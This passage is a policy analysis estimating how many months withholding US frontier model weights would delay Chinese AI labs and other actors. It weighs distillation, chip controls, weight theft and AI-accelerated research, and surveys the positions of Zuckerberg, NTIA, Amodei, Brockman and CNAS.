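One benefit of having US weights would be that labs could skip the pretraining run that an equal model of their own would need. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train. At V3's speed and assumed rental price, that would take about 8 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million. The money is trivial, but the GPU time matters because chips are scarce. If pretraining runs take up a fifth of a lab's computing power, skipping them leaves a quarter more for everything else. By the rough formula used earlier to relate computing power to lag, that shortens the lag by ln(1.25)/ln(13) years, or about one month.

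A stronger base model would probably help more. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 showed how much a lab can add through post-training alone. In other examples, R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI than V3, and Qwen3 gained about five points between April and July 2025. Gains like these equal four to six months of American progress. If a Chinese lab could add that much to a downloaded frontier American model, its version would be ahead of the original.

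It would have trouble adding that much, though, because V3 and the first Qwen3 had received little reinforcement learning by later standards, while American companies already put a great deal of it into their models before release. Those companies could also publish only the finished model and keep the base model. A further gain of one to three months seems more realistic. Adding that to the earlier estimate of five months, withholding US weights would set the power back by six to eight months.

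Weights would also make distillation much more effective. Anyone who has them can read the model's full reasoning and its probability for every possible next word, which API customers normally cannot. They can also see the model's design and generate as many answers as their chips allow. A Chinese company could use all this to train a smaller model that suits its own chips.

Relying on American weights would also be risky for China. Labs that stopped pretraining would lose practice at it, and American companies could stop publishing at any time. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence warned about this dependence when many Chinese developers built on Llama. So the leading labs would probably keep training their own base models and use American weights as a supplement. They would save less computing power that way, but would benefit just as much from having a better teacher model.

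### Scarce chips and a growing lag

Running a published model still takes chips, and China is short of them. *Red Lines* quotes Z.ai as "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference." The shortage is a good reason to think that American weights would not quickly transform the Chinese economy. It is weaker evidence that withholding them does China no harm, because a Chinese model of equal ability needs chips too. The shortage reduces the value of both models, though it might affect the American one more if its developer designed it for a company with plenty of chips.

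Many government uses need little hardware. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could hold about 550 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, and each copy can handle many requests at once. That would be plenty for a hacking unit or a group of intelligence analysts, though far too little for a national chatbot. Luong adds that open models reduce the computing power needed to deploy AI in factories, and that these deployments generate industrial data China can use for further training. Chinese developers already supply good models for factories, so American weights would presumably add less there.

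The lag could also grow. If American companies cut off access to their models' outputs, Chinese labs would need perhaps two more months to match them. If tighter chip controls halved the labs' computing power relative to the leaders', the lag would grow by about three months, by the same rough formula. The lag would then be about 11 months, and withholding US weights would set a major power back 10, or nearly 12 ECI points at the present rate. Chris McGuire expects a US lead of years if Washington closes every loophole.

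This makes withheld weights and withheld chips complementary. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 50 times as much computing as V4. Had xAI published the weights, Chinese labs would have received the results of more computing than they could have used on any single model. This comparison overstates their gain, since Kimi K2 Thinking nearly equaled Grok 4 four months later with a tiny fraction of the computing. Still, anyone who expects chip controls to produce a lead of years should oppose publishing frontier weights, because that would give most of the lead away. Those who expect smuggling and foreign data centers to keep the lag near six months have much less reason to object.

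### If AI speeds up AI research

Each month of lead is worth more when progress is faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and there are signs that progress is accelerating again because American labs now use AI to do much of their research.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports their main estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards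 Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Part of this 1.7-fold speedup came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. The American frontier as a whole rose by about 15 points a year in the first period and 18 in the second, which is only about 1.2 times as fast. Outsiders can therefore see an acceleration, but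 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Suppose the gap today is seven points, the American rate doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, and the best Chinese score keeps rising by about 12 points a year, as it did between R1 and Kimi K3. After a year the gap would be 23 points. The measured lag would be only about 10 months, because American models would have passed the Chinese level that recently. But Chinese labs would need nearly two years to reach the level American models had attained by then, more than three times as long as they would need to close today's gap. This forward-looking lag is the one that matters for withholding.

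If Chinese labs also doubled their pace, to 24 points a year, the gap would be 11 points and the forward-looking lag would be between five and six months. Chinese labs also use AI in their research, and Chinese models a few months behind should provide much of the same help. But they have fewer chips for running research agents and testing ideas, so they would probably speed up less than American labs.

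Released weights would matter most if a model were doing Anthropic's research, because a Chinese lab that downloaded the model could use it for its own research and gain some of the acceleration as well as the capability. The lab would still need chips for experiments, which would limit the benefit but not eliminate it, because a better research assistant also chooses better experiments.

Some people think the acceleration will soon become extreme. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Dario Amodei's essay on DeepSeek and export controls explains why even a short lead might then be decisive. If both countries had very powerful AI, he thought, China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses. If only the United States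 and its allies had it, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better ones. On that view, five months could matter more than all the earlier years of the competition. Naam's comparison with real work is a reason for doubt, and nobody has shown that the acceleration will compound. But if it did, a policy of publishing every frontier model would be very hard to reverse.

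### Unreleased models and stolen weights

Measurements of the lag compare public models, so they leave out the unreleased models that laboratories and governments have. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that an upcoming model called Astra had improved so much in internal tests that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities.

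An unreleased American model increases the American lead, but it doesn't change the delay caused by withholding weights. This report counts that delay from the day the developer would otherwise have published the weights. Unreleased Chinese models can shorten the delay, because the Chinese state may have a model before the public does. Z.ai, for example, had selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for about two weeks between announcing the model and releasing its weights. If the state also had the weights during that time, its delay was about two weeks shorter than if measured to the public release.

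Public releases may become a worse measure of Chinese labs' progress. The Wire China (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by banning public release. If Beijing imposed a ban, the measured lag would grow even if Chinese labs were catching up, and Americans could wrongly conclude that withholding US weights had become more effective.

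Theft would also shorten the delay. Mark Zuckerberg argued in his July 2024 essay that closing models to keep them from China "will not work," because China is good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly protected. If there is a 30% chance that China steals a model's weights as soon as the model comes out, the expected delay from withholding them falls by 30%, from five months to three and a half, and withholding becomes pointless only if theft is nearly certain.

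Stolen weights are also less useful than published ones. A government that wants to hide a theft cannot give the model to thousands of companies and universities, so fewer people can improve it. The public accusations against Chinese labs mostly concern outputs collected through fraudulent accounts. Labs would have less reason to collect outputs this way if they already had the weights, so the accusations are weak evidence that stealing weights has been harder than Zuckerberg suggested. The risk of theft seems a better argument for protecting weights than for publishing them.

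### Actors that cannot train a model

A terrorist group or a small state cannot replicate a frontier model, so its L is the time until somebody publishes an equally good one. Chinese labs have usually published one within months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) made its claim a little early, because the best open-weight model that month was well behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview by the end of August.

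As long as Chinese labs keep publishing their weights, withholding American weights delays a criminal gang by about as many months as it delays China, plus any lag between China's best models and its best open-weight ones. Those months can matter a great deal to the people the gang would attack. *Red Lines* names Russia, Iran, North Korea, criminals and terrorists among those who stand to benefit from open-weight models with weak safeguards.

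If Beijing stopped Chinese labs from publishing their weights, China would still have its own models after about six months, but groups that depend on downloads could wait indefinitely. American weights would then be the best available to those groups, and publishing them would do far more harm than it does now. A short delay for China therefore doesn't show that releasing American weights is safe, and the delay for everyone else depends partly on whether Beijing allows publication.

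### Who favors release, and who opposes it

Zuckerberg made the most direct case that withholding weights from China is useless. Besides citing the danger of theft, he argued that closed models would hurt American start-ups and universities while China got the leading models anyway, and that the United States gains more from an open ecosystem in which its companies work closely with the government and its allies. The Chinese record partly supports him, since Chinese labs did get close without American frontier weights. But he was defending Llama, which was not clearly the best American model. His argument is much weaker for a model that would advance China by five months.

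NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, recommended in July 2024 that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. It considered how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify limits. The cost calculated here is one measure of that added risk in China's case. This cost was small for the open models of 2024 and would be considerably larger for a frontier model today.

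The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 said that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards in business and research. It left release decisions to developers but promised them a supportive environment. CNAS notes that the plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for security reviews of Chinese models. Encouraging open weights while restricting chips makes sense if the published models trail the frontier by about six months, but the two policies would conflict if developers published frontier models.

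Amodei's essay is about chips, and he treats a lead as valuable mainly because of what AI may soon become. His argument implies that the weights of the best models should stay private too. However, he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Zuckerberg had in the opposite one.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sees the lag as a short period in which defenders can prepare. In *The Defender's Window*, published in August 2026, he wrote that OpenAI had restricted its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders earlier in the year, and that companies had since released open-weight models "only a few months behind the frontier." He expected the next one to make threats considerably worse, and he linked to GLM-5.3, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes. To show what defenders can do with the time, he described asking a public OpenAI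 model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. A bank has far more software and has to test every change, but it can still fix a lot in five months.

CNAS objects to making the gap between American and Chinese models the main question. It argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better, and that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. Its six recommendations, beginning with public risk assessments within 72 hours of each release, all deal with Chinese models and not with American weights. In a follow-up article in August, CNAS (2026) went further and urged Washington to "go on offense" against Chinese developers.

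CNAS is right that an American lead does not protect against what Chinese models can already do. But if China needs a capability its models lack for a cyber campaign, keeping American weights private delays that capability by about five months. Defenders can use that time regardless of how large the gap is between the two countries' best models.

In July, Chow listed control of access to frontier American models as one of three questions facing Washington, along with whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. The answers may conflict. Keeping the best weights private preserves a lead of some months over China, but leaves countries that want to run models themselves with few American alternatives to Qwen, Kimi and GLM.
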